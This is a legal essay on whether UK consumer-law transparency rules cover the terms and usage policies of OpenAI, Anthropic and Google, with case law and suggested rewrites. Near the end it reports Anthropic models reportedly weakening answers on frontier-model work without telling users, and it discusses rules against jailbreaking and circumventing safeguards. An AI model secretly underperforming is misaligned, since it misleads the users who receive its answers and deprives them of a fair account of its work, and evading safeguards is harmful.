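Some of the revisions would not look good today. The promise to install goods "within a reasonable time" is as vague as the price clause that the CMA criticised in 2026, though it does less harm, because the law already entitles a customer who has agreed no date to installation within a reasonable time. An estate agent's contract made commission payable for introducing a buyer "howsoever affected". The OFT accepted "directly or indirectly" instead, which is barely clearer. The OFT cautioned that it could not confirm any wording as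 definitely fair. The CMA keeps a later collection of these examples online as a historical record, not as part of its current guidance.

### Why a clear term can still be unfair

The transparency requirement and the fairness test are separate, and a term can pass one and fail the other. A dating agency called Connections reserved the right to suspend a member who, "in its sole opinion", was misusing the service or behaving inappropriately. The term was easy to understand, but the OFT objected because the agency alone decided whether a member had broken the rules. Under the replacement, the behaviour had to be inappropriate by an objective standard, and the agency had to give written reasons and let the member take the decision to an outside body. The deleted clause about the masculine and the feminine, by contrast, was tiresome to read but did not disadvantage anyone.

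Under section 62 of the 2015 Act, a term is unfair only if it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment and does so contrary to good faith. Letting the business, but not the customer, cancel or alter the contract can cause such an imbalance. In a 2001 case about a bank's loan terms, the House of Lords described good faith as open and fair dealing. Openness means setting terms out fully and clearly, with no hidden traps. Fair dealing means not taking advantage of the customer's weaker position, including any lack of experience or bargaining power.

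*ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015) shows how the two parts fit together. A driver who overstayed a two-hour limit in a free retail car park challenged an £85 charge. The charge was more than he would have owed the landowner under the general law, but the Supreme Court held that it was not contrary to good faith. The signs were clear, drivers could easily avoid the charge, and the operator had a legitimate reason to keep spaces free for other shoppers. The operator needed that reason as well as clear signs.

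The 1999 version of the Grey List included terms that let a business end the contract at its discretion when the consumer has no such right, and terms that bind consumers who had no real chance to read them before agreeing. A term is not automatically unfair because it is on the list, and terms that are not listed can also be unfair.

The two duties also have different consequences. A consumer can disregard an unfair term, and the rest of the contract continues where possible, but an unclear term may still bind. The Act also sets no fixed payment like New York's $50. But unclear drafting makes a finding of bad faith against the business more likely, and an enforcer can act over the wording alone.

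It can also cost the business the core exemption, which section 64 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* reserves for terms that are prominent as well as transparent. A term is prominent only if the business brings it to the consumer's attention in such a way that the average consumer would be aware of it. The 1999 Regulations had required only plain language. Courts interpret the exemption narrowly:

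- The main subject matter covers only the essential obligations. The High Court treated a gym's monthly fee and minimum membership period in this way in 2011.
- The price part protects the amount that customers pay for what they receive. A court can still review when they pay, how they pay and how the price may change.
- A charge for nothing in particular falls outside the exemption, and the Foxtons sales commission was one of these.
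- A term of a kind on the Grey List never qualifies, however clear it is.

A provider that states its monthly price clearly at sign-up does not have to show that the price is good value, but it may well have to defend a clause that lets it raise the price later.

### When the wording is doubtful

If a term could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails under section 69 of the 2015 Act. For example, a right to cancel "within one month of the renewal date" could mean the month before that date or the month after, so a subscriber who cancels in either month is in time. Regulation 7 of the 1999 Regulations contained the same rule for written terms, and the Act extended it to consumer notices.

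The rule that courts must read an ambiguous term in the consumer's favour does not apply when an enforcer seeks an injunction against the term. Otherwise a business could defend the term by relying on the favourable reading, then keep using it with customers who did not know about that reading.

The rule can remedy unclear drafting only where a term has two or more possible meanings. Many unclear terms have only one, which is hard to find or too general to be useful. A court could decide that "reasonable notice" of a price rise means a month, but the customer would still not know how large the rise might be. In the bank charges case, the High Court rejected limiting the plain-language test to terms whose meaning is in doubt.

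### The dispute over the 2026 guidance

The CMA published a draft of its guidance on 22 January 2026 and received 11 formal responses, from trade associations, a law firm, the consumer group Which? and others. Five respondents objected to the draft's use of behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make decisions. The CMA did not say which respondents objected.

In the disputed passage, the CMA states that most people do not read standard contracts thoroughly, are strongly influenced by presentation, pay little attention to remote events such as termination fees, and may prefer £5 today to £25 next week. The five respondents argued that this treated the average consumer as inherently vulnerable and inattentive, and so lowered a legal standard that describes an observant and circumspect person. They wanted the CMA to say that businesses need not compensate for customers' biases,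 and that behavioural research was only background.

Two other respondents said that, after *Foxtons* and *Zhang*, businesses could no longer safely rely on a customer having read or understood anything, and that consumers should take some responsibility for what they agree to. Three pointed to the size of the possible fines. Some cited *Parker-Grennan v Camelot*, a 2024 ruling in favour of a lottery operator over its online terms, as a more modern approach.

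The CMA replied that the law itself presumes that consumers are the weaker party, and that the House of Lords had said so in 2001. It denied that businesses were responsible for customers' biases. It said its remarks on behaviour were a general starting point, and that the attention expected of the average consumer would still depend on the contract. It also said that *Camelot* was largely about whether terms had become part of the contract, which is a different question from whether they are transparent. It left the passage on behaviour unchanged but added the suggestions for online contracts.

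The objection is weaker than it first looks, because the CMA did not rely only on behavioural research for its claim that careful people skip the small print. Judges said the same in *Foxtons*, *Zhang* and other cases when applying the legal standard. The respondents had a stronger point about the practical burden. If a circumspect customer may not read the contract, a clear clause deep inside it may not be enough, and the business has to judge which terms are surprising enough to need a warning at sign-up. The guidance gives examples but no general test for deciding this, and a firm that gets it wrong risks a large fine.

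Three respondents made a similar argument about the core exemption. They said the draft had narrowed it so that familiar administrative fees would fall outside it, and that UK courts no longer had to follow the EU court's restrictive approach. The CMA answered that the earlier EU rulings still apply until a court with the power to depart from them does so. It also noted that a fee outside the exemption is not automatically unlawful. The business has to show that the fee is fair, and many ordinary fees would pass that test.

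## Whether the duty covers AI providers' terms and linked policies

The transparency requirement covers the terms that ordinary users of ChatGPT and Claude accept, whether or not they pay, and the linked usage policies. It is harder to apply to people who use one account for both work and home, and to rules so deep in the linked documents that they may never have become part of the contract.

### One account for work and home

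The 2015 Act protects consumers in their dealings with traders. OpenAI and Anthropic are traders, since the definition covers anyone acting for purposes relating to their business, including non-profit organisations. A consumer is an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their own trade, business, craft or profession, so a company cannot be a consumer, and neither can a sole trader when buying for the business.

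Someone who uses a product partly for work is still a consumer if their purposes are mainly outside work. The CMA gives the example of someone who buys a kettle for their home and also uses it on the one day a week they work from home. That person is a consumer, but a sole trader who buys a printer and uses it 95% for the business probably isn't. A ChatGPT user who plans meals, checks a child's homework and occasionally drafts a work email is a consumer, like the kettle buyer.

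An account used about equally for work and home falls between the kettle and printer examples. A provider that denies the user was a consumer has to prove it. The best evidence would be the user's conversations with the AI, which the provider might not want to go through in open court.

Some AI customers sign up through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. The same test applies to them:

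| User | Consumer? |
|---|---|
| Someone who uses free ChatGPT for recipes and the odd work email | Yes |
| A freelance copywriter who uses Claude almost entirely for clients | Probably not |
| A hobbyist who pays for API access to build a game for friends | Yes |
| An employee using the company's ChatGPT Enterprise account for work | No |
| A company that connects Claude to its website | No |

A hobbyist who uses an AI provider's API is a consumer, whatever the provider calls the contract, because the test depends on the person's purpose. Anthropic's UK consumer terms cover API keys that individuals use, but OpenAI supplies its API under its Business Terms. If a UK hobbyist accepts the Business Terms, section 68 requires those terms to be plain and intelligible to the average consumer, but OpenAI presumably did not write them for consumers.

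OpenAI's Europe terms also end with an addendum for people who use its services "for commercial or business use". It caps OpenAI's liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, applies California law and prevails over the rest of the terms. The Act's definition of a consumer includes people acting "mainly" outside their work, but the addendum has no similar test for mixed use. Someone who uses a personal account for one work report can't tell whether the addendum applies to that report, to the whole account or not at all. That person is still a consumer, so the addendum must meet the transparency requirement, and on this point it probably fails.

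An earlier version of Anthropic's UK consumer terms had a similar problem. It copied the Act's definition of a consumer, including "wholly or mainly", but in another clause users agreed not to use the service "for any commercial or business purposes". A user who did a little work on Claude could therefore keep the law's protection but break the contract.

Opening an account with a work email address can cause further confusion, because OpenAI may move the account into the employer's business account after notice from either OpenAI or the employer. The employer's administrator can then see the conversations and restrict access, even if the person signed up at home to plan a wedding.

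### Free accounts

The UK duty covers free accounts as well as paid ones. The CMA treats any consumer contract or notice used in connection with digital content as subject to the fairness and transparency requirements, "whether it is paid for or supplied free". Under New York's law, by contrast, a provider of free accounts could argue that it is not a "seller" and owes its users nothing.

Payment does affect other rights. People who buy digital content are entitled to have it work properly and match its description. Those who hand over personal data instead of money do not get these rights, except where the content causes damage. A person on the free version of ChatGPT may therefore have no claim under these rules if it works badly, but is still entitled to terms they can understand. That entitlement would be the same if a chatbot were a service rather than digital content, because Part 2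 of the Act applies to consumer contracts of every kind.

English law requires each side of a contract to give something in return, so a provider might argue that it has no contract with free users. That would contradict OpenAI's own terms, under which people form a contract when they use the service. Free users also give OpenAI permission to use their conversations and promise to follow its rules. Courts require only that what they give has some value, even if it is not a fair price for access.

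Children are a harder case, because OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 and many contracts do not bind people under 18 in English law. Even if the terms do not bind a 15-year-old as a contract, they are still a written communication about what that user may and may not do. The Act treats such a communication as a consumer notice and requires it to be transparent.

### Usage policies on separate pages

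OpenAI and Anthropic both make their usage policies part of the contract, so section 68 applies to them as written terms.

The duty still applies when the rules are on another web page. The CMA, relying on the *Foxtons* case, explains that a single term can consist of several provisions in different contract documents if together they create a particular right or obligation. OpenAI bans real-money gambling in its usage policies, but its power to close the account of someone who breaks the ban is in its Terms of Use. A user has to understand both to know what the ban means in practice. Even if each page is clear by itself, the term could fall short of the duty if readers have no good way to connect them.

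Even if a usage policy were not part of the contract, it would be a consumer notice. Consumer notices include communications about either side's rights or duties, as long as it is reasonable to assume that consumers are meant to see them. The CMA's examples include a payment sign in a car park and the rules of conduct on the wall of a gym or swimming pool.

A usage policy serves much the same purpose as the gym rules. The software end-user licence agreement (EULA) is an even closer match among the CMA's examples. The Act was meant to cover these licences even when they are not part of the customer's contract.

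Whether a policy is a contract term or a notice matters for other purposes. The Grey List does not formally apply to notices, though the CMA uses it to illustrate how a notice can be unfair. The core exemption does not apply to notices. A provider also cannot claim that a customer broke the contract by ignoring a rule that was not part of it, which could decide whether a customer whose account was closed gets a refund.

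Anthropic's single policy for consumers and businesses falls into both categories. It is a consumer notice even though it also addresses businesses, because the definition requires only that consumers are meant to see it. Its contents are also contract terms, because Anthropic has made the whole policy part of its agreement with consumers, including the requirements for high-risk business uses.

OpenAI keeps its privacy policy outside the contract, but the parts that explain how to object to a use of one's data are very likely a consumer notice, because they clearly concern the user's rights. OpenAI could argue that passages that only describe its practices do not concern rights or obligations, but these would be difficult to separate from the rest of the policy, since people need the descriptions to decide whether to object.

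### Foreign law and arbitration

UK users of ChatGPT and Claude contract with foreign companies. Under section 74 of the 2015 Act, Part 2 applies even if the parties choose another country's law, provided the contract has a close connection with the UK.

The CMA considers a contract likely to have a close connection with the UK if it results from the business directing its activities at UK consumers, if the parties make or perform it in the UK, or if enforcing it would substantially affect people there. The consumer's home address may be relevant but is not decisive. After its 2026 consultation, the CMA clarified how the Act may apply to overseas businesses.

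In *Soleymani v Nifty Gateway* (2022), a collector had bid $650,000 for a digital artwork on a US auction site whose terms required arbitration and applied New York law. The Court of Appeal held that an English court, not the arbitrator, should decide whether the arbitration clause was unfair to him.

In *Payward v Chechetkin* (2023), an English customer lost more than £600,000 on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken. The exchange won an arbitration in California, but the High Court refused to enforce the award because doing so would have deprived him of the protection of UK law. The court found a close connection with the UK because he lived in England, contracted with an English company and paid in sterling through English bank accounts.

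That part of *Payward* does not help OpenAI's UK customers, because they do not contract with an English company. But OpenAI publishes terms specifically for residents of Europe and the UK, names the company that serves the UK and includes a clause about UK claims, so it would struggle to deny that it directs its business at UK consumers.

Neither company's main consumer terms apply the law of a country outside the UK to UK users. OpenAI's clause for UK users is "The law of the jurisdiction where you are a resident will govern these Terms." If a dispute cannot be resolved, "you or we can go to your local courts". The earlier version of Anthropic's UK terms had the clause "These Terms are governed by English law", and let users sue either in England or in their home courts elsewhere in the UK. Choosing English law for a customer in Glasgow does not affect the duty, because Part 2 applies throughout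 the UK.

These terms contain no arbitration clause. Such a clause would have little effect against most chatbot users, because the Arbitration Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to consumers for money claims of up to £5,000.

The exception is OpenAI's business addendum, which requires all claims to be brought in San Francisco courts. A company that accepts it may be bound by it. Someone who uses the account mainly for personal purposes could rely on section 74 against the choice of California law. They could also argue that the San Francisco requirement is unfair because it would deter almost anyone from suing over a monthly subscription.

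### How a click makes linked terms binding

Courts developed the rules on incorporation in cases about tickets and printed forms. Terms can bind a customer who has never read them if the business took reasonable steps to draw attention to them. The more burdensome or unusual a term is, the more prominently the business must point it out.

The Court of Appeal, in *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024), considered for the first time how these rules apply online. Mrs Parker-Grennan had opened a National Lottery account in 2009 by ticking a box to accept several sets of terms, which she could open through links and menus. In 2015 she paid £5 to play an instant-win game. Her screen showed that she had won £10, with two 15s flashing. Because of a software error, it also showed two 1s, which did not flash, above a prize of £1 million. She took a screenshot and claimed the £1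 million.

She lost because, on the court's reading of the rules, she had won only £10. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the terms were part of her contract, but the judges discussed the question because no appeal court had done so before. Their views on that question are persuasive but do not strictly bind other courts.

Lady Justice Andrews thought that a business must give customers a sufficient opportunity to read the terms, and that a link or drop-down menu can be enough. Mrs Parker-Grennan's barrister argued that the site should have made players open the terms before accepting them. The judge replied that people would then scroll to the bottom without reading, or give up and leave. Camelot kept no statistics on how many customers opened the terms voluntarily.

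Besides providing a link, Camelot had also named each set of rules on the original sign-up screen. When the terms changed, players saw a summary and had to click "I Accept" before they could continue. The rules were in plain English, and one set had a glossary. The Court of Appeal warned that a click might not be enough if a website gave people too little time to read the terms, or spread them over so many links that they were not really accessible, but it did not say how many links would be too many.

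The companies did worse in cases about harsher clauses. In *Spreadex Ltd v Cochrane* (2012), a customer of a spread-betting firm had clicked to accept a customer agreement and three other documents. He said that while he was away, his girlfriend's son made trades that cost him about £50,000. The firm relied on a clause that made him liable for trades he had not authorised. The judge said it would have been "close to a miracle" if he had read the relevant sentence, and held that the clause was unfair.

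A blackjack player had similar success in *Green v Petfre (Gibraltar) Ltd (T/A Betfred)* (2021). His winnings stood at £1,722,500.24 after several hours of play, but Betfred refused to pay because of a glitch in the game. According to the law firm Linklaters, the company relied on clauses it had given him more than five years earlier, in 24 closely typed pages of terms, a 9-page end-user licence agreement and the game rules. The High Court held that the clauses were obscure, poorly signposted and unfair, and ordered Betfred to pay.

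Mayer Brown's *Do exclusions of liability work online* (2021) notes that, under another part of the ruling, the relevant contract may form when the company provides the service rather than when the customer opens the account. The company might then have to show that it gave fair notice of the terms in force on the day of the dispute.

The facts in *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (High Court, 2025) resembled Mrs Parker-Grennan's. Mrs Durber was playing a Paddy Power game on her iPad in October 2020 when a prize wheel stopped at a "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71. The company paid her the "Daily Jackpot" of £20,265.14. A programmer had swapped the two prizes on the wheel seven weeks earlier, and nobody had noticed.

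Paddy Power relied on a clause under which its server records prevailed over the customer's screen, and on another that excluded its liability for systems or communications errors and allowed it to cancel the bet. Mrs Durber relied on the game's own rules, which were a page and a half long and included an instruction to spin the wheel "to determine" which jackpot the player would win.

The judge decided the case by reading the documents together. The company's terms gave the game rules priority in any conflict, so the wheel determined the prize. The clause on systems errors did not cover a programmer's mistake, because a similar clause elsewhere in the terms listed human errors separately. The judge chose the reading more favourable to the consumer, as section 69 of the 2015 Act requires.

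He added that the two clauses had never become part of the contract and would have been unfair if they had. They were in the middle of 45 pages, and the index did not list them. Mrs Durber had agreed to terms in 2011, but the company no longer had a copy of them and had no evidence that it had told her about the changes it made in August 2020. It also offered no evidence that such clauses were normal in the industry.

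Mrs Parker-Grennan's screen and the lottery's computer both showed that she had won £10, while Mrs Durber's screen clearly showed a £1 million win. Camelot relied on rules that explained how to win, whereas Paddy Power relied on clauses that took away a prize won under its own rules.

### ChatGPT's sign-up screen

In 2025 people could use ChatGPT without an account. Small text on the page stated that by messaging ChatGPT they agreed to the Terms and had read the Privacy Policy, and linked to both. The sign-up page had a similar line beside the continue button. Neither line mentioned the usage policies, which users could reach through a link in the terms.

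Camelot did more than this, by having its players tick a box on a screen that named each set of rules. But the line was next to what users had to click, and people expect an online service to have conditions. A court would probably hold that the Terms of Use formed part of the contract with account holders. This is less certain for people without accounts. The CMA notes that licence terms may stay outside the contract where people can see them but are not asked to accept them, though OpenAI did tell ChatGPT users what they were agreeing to.

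The usage policies are probably part of the contract too, at least for ordinary rules such as a ban on fraud. OpenAI links to them near the top of its terms and describes them in a sentence. It is more doubtful whether the documents linked from the Service terms are part of the contract. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if it showed people the Wallet terms when they turned on the Wallet than if it relied on a chain of links from the sign-up page.

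Some clauses might need a warning of their own. ChatGPT users are responsible for "all activities that occur under your account". If OpenAI relied on this clause to make a parent pay for something a child had bought through ChatGPT, the dispute would resemble *Spreadex*. The clause that lets an employer take control of an account is also surprising, because the user's boss could then see private conversations. OpenAI's promise of notice before the transfer helps, but it may come only after months of personal conversations, and OpenAI may skip the notice if the employer has already warned staff that it can monitor accounts.

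When a provider changes its terms, the question is whether customers have accepted the new version, which Paddy Power could not show in *Durber*. OpenAI promises notice of harmful changes and treats people who keep using the service as accepting them. This is much better than giving no notice, as in *Durber*, but weaker than requiring customers to click "I Accept", as Camelot did. It may be enough for routine changes if OpenAI can show that it sent the notices and what the terms were at the time.

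A provider that fails these tests cannot enforce the hidden rule as a contract term, but the rule must still meet the transparency requirement because it is a written notice to consumers.

### Arguments against coverage

Section 73 of the 2015 Act excludes terms and notices from Part 2 to the extent that they reflect mandatory legal provisions, so providers could argue that the duty does not apply to rules that simply repeat the law. A ban on creating child sexual abuse material, for example, matches a criminal offence. But the exclusion covers a term only as far as it matches the law, and many usage restrictions go further. OpenAI forbids real-money gambling, which is legal in the UK. The power to close an account also comes from the contract, even if the user's conduct was a crime.

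The consumer terms have to be transparent even if many people who pay for AI use it mostly for work, because Anthropic offers the same terms to people who use Claude at home. Many Claude Code subscribers may well use it mainly for their jobs. Those who do could not rely on the Act in a dispute, but they benefit from the clearer wording too.

The practical objection is more serious. A usage policy has to be precise enough for a company building a medical product and simple enough for someone asking for a recipe, and a single text may not be both. The Act makes no allowance for this difficulty, but it doesn't require a single text. Anthropic already has separate main contracts for consumers and businesses, and could write a shorter usage policy for people who only chat with Claude.

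## Applying the test to usage restrictions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies both date from November 2026. The version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on the company's site in August 2026 dated from December 2024. It has 20 rules in fewer than 400 words. Anthropic's policy has 88 bulleted prohibitions for all users, under 15 headings, before its rules for high-risk uses.

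The CMA expects terms to let consumers make an informed choice. For usage restrictions, that depends on whether the average consumer can tell what a rule forbids and what the provider may do to someone who breaks it.

### Which rules a user can apply

Some rules name a banned act, while others require judgement about harm, deception or quality. A few depend on facts that only the provider knows, such as what its automated systems look for.

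| What the rule depends on | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named act | Real-money gambling | Using another account to get round a ban | Tracking people without their consent |
| Judgement | "Academic dishonesty" | "Needless" cruelty to AI models | "The insulting of others" |
| Facts users cannot see | "Circumventing our safeguards" | Limits on an account that Anthropic suspects of a breach | Restrictions after "repeated violations" |

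Rules that need judgement can cover a lot of harmless use. Anthropic forbids people to "trivialize" graphic violence, which could describe most jokes about slasher films. Under Google's rule on insults, a user can't be sure whether Gemini may write a rude birthday poem about a friend. Google adds that it "may make exceptions" on artistic and other grounds, but the user does not know in advance whether the poem would qualify.

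OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards raises a different problem, because users cannot see the safeguards. When ChatGPT refuses a request, users often rephrase it without knowing whether OpenAI would treat the second attempt as a clarification or a breach. Anthropic handles this better by forbidding only intentional bypassing and telling users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

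Users are also responsible for text they did not write. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators answer 59 questions about the terms of each of six AI services, as those terms stood on 6 November 2025. The researchers found that providers make users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the rules, at the risk of losing their accounts, but give them no information about how the model works and no control over it. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users responsible for ensuring that output breaks neither the law nor the terms. If an innocent question about a neighbour produces a defamatory paragraph, the user can choose not to share it but could not have prevented it.

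### Gambling and AI-written text

OpenAI's ban on using its services for "real money gambling" is among the clearest rules in its policy. The average consumer would understand that ChatGPT must not place bets for them, but would be less sure whether they may ask it to explain odds, pick a horse in the Grand National or keep a spreadsheet of poker losses. Gambling is legal in the UK, so the law does not help them decide.

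OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access or "experience other penalties", which it does not describe. If a dispute reached court, the reading most favourable to the consumer would probably limit the gambling rule to placing bets and running gambling services. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence saying whether users may ask for betting tips.

The three providers' rules on presenting AI text as human work differ more. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a condolence letter, signs it and posts it.

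- Under OpenAI's terms of service, users may not represent that output was "human-generated when it was not". A signature might count as such a representation.
- Anthropic forbids users to submit "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". It is unclear whether a private letter is work, or whose permission would be proper.
- Google forbids people to misrepresent where content came from by claiming that only a human created it, "in order to deceive".

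Google's rule is the easiest to apply because it specifies both the act and the intention. The letter writer has not broken it because they made no claim about who drafted the letter. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as unaided work would break all three rules. A student who only had a chatbot correct the grammar would have to check the school's own rules, a step neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions.

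### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The policy lists it last of nine bullets under a heading on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct. The other eight are mostly about harm to people, such as encouraging suicide or harassing someone.

Anthropic set out the limits of the ban in a separate announcement, not in the policy itself. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company will apply the ban only in extreme cases, where people are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt.

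Someone who reads only the policy will understand each word of the ban but may not know what it covers. A writer who has Claude play a tormented robot in a horror story could reasonably wonder whether the scene is "needless". The ordinary meaning of cruelty is less helpful than usual, because people disagree about whether a language model can suffer.

The consequences are also unclear. A paragraph near the top of the policy allows Anthropic to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules, so on the text a subscriber could lose an account for being cruel to Claude. The bullet itself does not explicitly mention banning users, as Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. Sood also reports that a member of Anthropic's staff, replying to a post on X, described Claude's ability to end abusive conversations as the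 main way of handling such behaviour.

The ban probably falls short of the transparency requirement as it stands. The leaflets that the High Court thought helpful in the bank charges case were ones that customers read before they signed. Few subscribers will have seen Anthropic's announcement, and fewer still a staff member's reply on X. The ban could be rewritten like this:

> Do not keep being cruel to Claude for no reason. This rule is for extreme cases. You can still swear at Claude when it gets something wrong, argue with it, write dark fiction or test how it responds, as long as you do not try to get round its safeguards. Claude may end a chat that breaks this rule. If you carry on in new chats, we will warn you before we suspend your account.

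Most of this comes from Anthropic's own explanations. The words about safeguards are there because the same policy forbids jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its limits, and a reader might otherwise take "test how it responds" as permission to do that. The promise of a warning is new, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to make it, since the current policy allows suspension without one. The OFT's rewrites often required firms to make similar decisions, because a firm has to choose a consequence before it can state it plainly.

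### Whether OpenAI banned legal and medical advice

In autumn 2025 many people believed that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from giving legal and medical advice. The policy that took effect on 29 October prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Practice Source, a website on legal publishing, described this as a clearer new rule that created a quandary for "lazy lawyers" who use ChatGPT. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health AI, wrote on X in early November that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

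Singhal was right about the history, since the previous policy had a similar rule. But that rule was in a section for developers who build products on OpenAI's models. In October 2025 OpenAI merged its rules into what its changelog calls "a universal set of policies", so the developer rule became part of a list that told every user what they "cannot use our services for". On an ordinary reading, a person who described a rash to ChatGPT and asked what to do was using the service for tailored medical advice.

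So OpenAI's contract appeared to forbid people to ask such questions, although OpenAI had not stopped ChatGPT from answering them. The confusion is good evidence that the clause was unclear, because people who work with legal texts were among those who took it for a new ban. It does not prove that the average consumer would have misread the clause, since press reports tend to exaggerate.

The version in force since November 2026 is much better. It forbids people to build or offer AI tools that "provide others with tailored advice" of a kind that needs a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The words "provide others" make clear that people may ask about their own rash or tenancy. They may not find out about the change, though, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified rules on training other models, on teenagers and on high-stakes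 uses, but does not mention the rule on advice.

The phrase "requires a license" also matches UK law poorly. In England and Wales, anyone may give general legal advice, and only authorised lawyers may carry out certain activities, such as conducting litigation. A UK hobbyist who builds a chatbot about tenants' rights might conclude that the rule does not apply, which may not be what OpenAI intended.

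Anthropic's policy still has the problem that OpenAI has fixed. Its high-risk rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to provide a recommendation in areas such as law, medicine and finance. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches "an individual who might rely on it". The medical category includes interpreting someone's symptoms or test results. General information is exempt only if Claude does not apply it to the individual's circumstances. Nothing exempts people who ask about themselves.

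Anthropic probably has clinics, law firms and app developers in mind, since it also requires that the person affected be told that AI was involved, and someone who typed the question would already know. A consumer would win on this point because a term with more than one possible meaning is read in the way most favourable to the consumer. But someone who pastes blood-test results into Claude and wants to follow the policy may conclude that a doctor has to see the answer first. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding "These rules do not apply when you ask about your own situation."

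### Decisions about other people

OpenAI has not fixed a related clause in its Europe terms. Under the clause, users may not use output about somebody in ways that "could have a legal or material impact" on the individual concerned. Its examples are decisions on credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, law and medicine.

Read literally, the clause covers a good deal of what people do with ChatGPT. A reference for a former colleague could affect that person's employment. A letter appealing against a parent's parking fine could have a legal impact on the parent. The user is a person too, so the clause might even cover polishing one's own CV. The usage policies, which are part of the same contract, contain a milder rule that forbids automating high-stakes actions in similar areas "without human review". A user who has read both documents cannot tell whether checking the output makes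 such a use acceptable. If the milder rule is the one OpenAI means, the clause could say:

> You must not let ChatGPT decide things that matter for other people, such as who gets a job, a flat, a loan or medical treatment. A person must make the decision and check any facts ChatGPT supplies. You can use ChatGPT to help you write a reference, an appeal or a complaint. You can also use it to think through decisions about your own life, but it makes mistakes, so you should check anything serious with a professional.

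The rewrite shifts the emphasis from the output to the decision, where the harm arises. It uses the same condition as the usage policies, so readers no longer have to reconcile two rules. It is longer than the original because it addresses things people commonly do that the original wording appears to forbid. If OpenAI does intend the stricter rule, which would surprise many users, it should state that rule just as plainly.

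### Suspension and account closure

Users need to know how the provider decides that they have broken a rule, whether it will warn them, and how to challenge a mistake. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes how Google enforces the policy of the same name.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for acting | OpenAI determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that there was a breach or that the use could cause harm | Anthropic suspects that the user may have broken the policy | Google confirms a violation |
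| Notice | Reasonable efforts before closing an account, with exceptions | A warning is possible but not promised | A message in the product, by email or both |
| Reasons | Not promised | Not promised in the usage policy | Not promised |
| Appeal | Through customer support | Described on a separate help site | Through a link in the notice |

Anthropic's threshold for ending access is the lowest, because its policy as worded requires only a suspicion that someone "may have violated" a rule. Anthropic may act more carefully in practice, but users have only the wording to go by. The policy does not mention appeals. Anthropic's consumer terms for the EEA and Switzerland refer readers to its support site for appeals, but they do so in the middle of a section otherwise about third-party content, where few people with a closed account would look.

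OpenAI promises to act reasonably and objectively, which limits its discretion. The dating agency that the OFT challenged accepted the same limit, but it also had to give written reasons and let members go to an outside body. OpenAI promises neither, though UK users can go to their local courts. OpenAI's grounds for closing an account include use that "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, which could cover almost any use.

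OpenAI promises notice when it closes an account, but not when it suspends or restricts one. Even when closing an account, it need not give notice if doing so is "not appropriate". Users therefore cannot know when to expect a warning, which they need so that they have time to export their conversations.

A subscriber whose account OpenAI closes partway through a paid month also cannot tell from the terms whether to expect a refund for the rest of it. The 2015 Act's Grey List includes terms that let a business keep money for services it has not yet supplied when the business itself ends the contract. OpenAI's contract does not contain such a term.

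Google confirms violations before it notifies users, and gives them an appeal link when they need it. However, the possible penalty is larger, because repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes email, photos and documents. A user experimenting with Gemini would hardly expect to put their email at risk. Google gives this warning on the help page, not in the policy, and does not explain how many violations count as repeated. Under the *Foxtons* approach, a business must bring such a surprising consequence to the consumer's attention.

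Other online companies' terms share these weaknesses. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier work by Loos and Luzak, who found that the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter were unlikely to pass the EU fairness test. The problems they identified included unilateral termination.

### Safeguards that Anthropic did not announce to users

In June 2026 Anthropic had to change a restriction that users could not detect. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that, according to the company's technical documentation, its Claude Fable and Mythos models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. A researcher could have received a deliberately weakened answer and assumed it was the best the model could produce.

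Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in "an under the table fashion" (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic soon told Wired that it would make the safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction.

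Most of those affected were probably professionals, whom the 2015 Act does not protect. But a hobbyist with a Claude subscription would have been a consumer, and could not have learned from the terms of service why the answers were poor. Technical documentation written for specialists does not make a restriction transparent to the average consumer.

### Do precise rules help people evade them?

Providers reasonably worry that spelling everything out would help people evade their restrictions. If Google announced that it restricts accounts after three violations, some people would commit two and then stop. If OpenAI described what its filters look for, scammers could reword their requests. Anthropic presumably kept its June safeguard secret to prevent evasion too, since a user who does not know that an answer has been weakened has no reason to try again.

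The worry that detailed terms help people evade the rules applies mainly to detection, and a provider can state what is forbidden without explaining how it catches people. In the bank charges case, the High Court treated a bank's unpublished practice of waiving fees as separate from the terms, which suggests that a provider need not publish its detection thresholds. The CMA thinks consumers should be able to assess how a contract will operate in practice, which favours more openness, but a general description of enforcement would probably be enough. For example, "We normally warn people first, but may close an account at once if someone is in danger" would tell most users what they need to know without helping a fraudster much.

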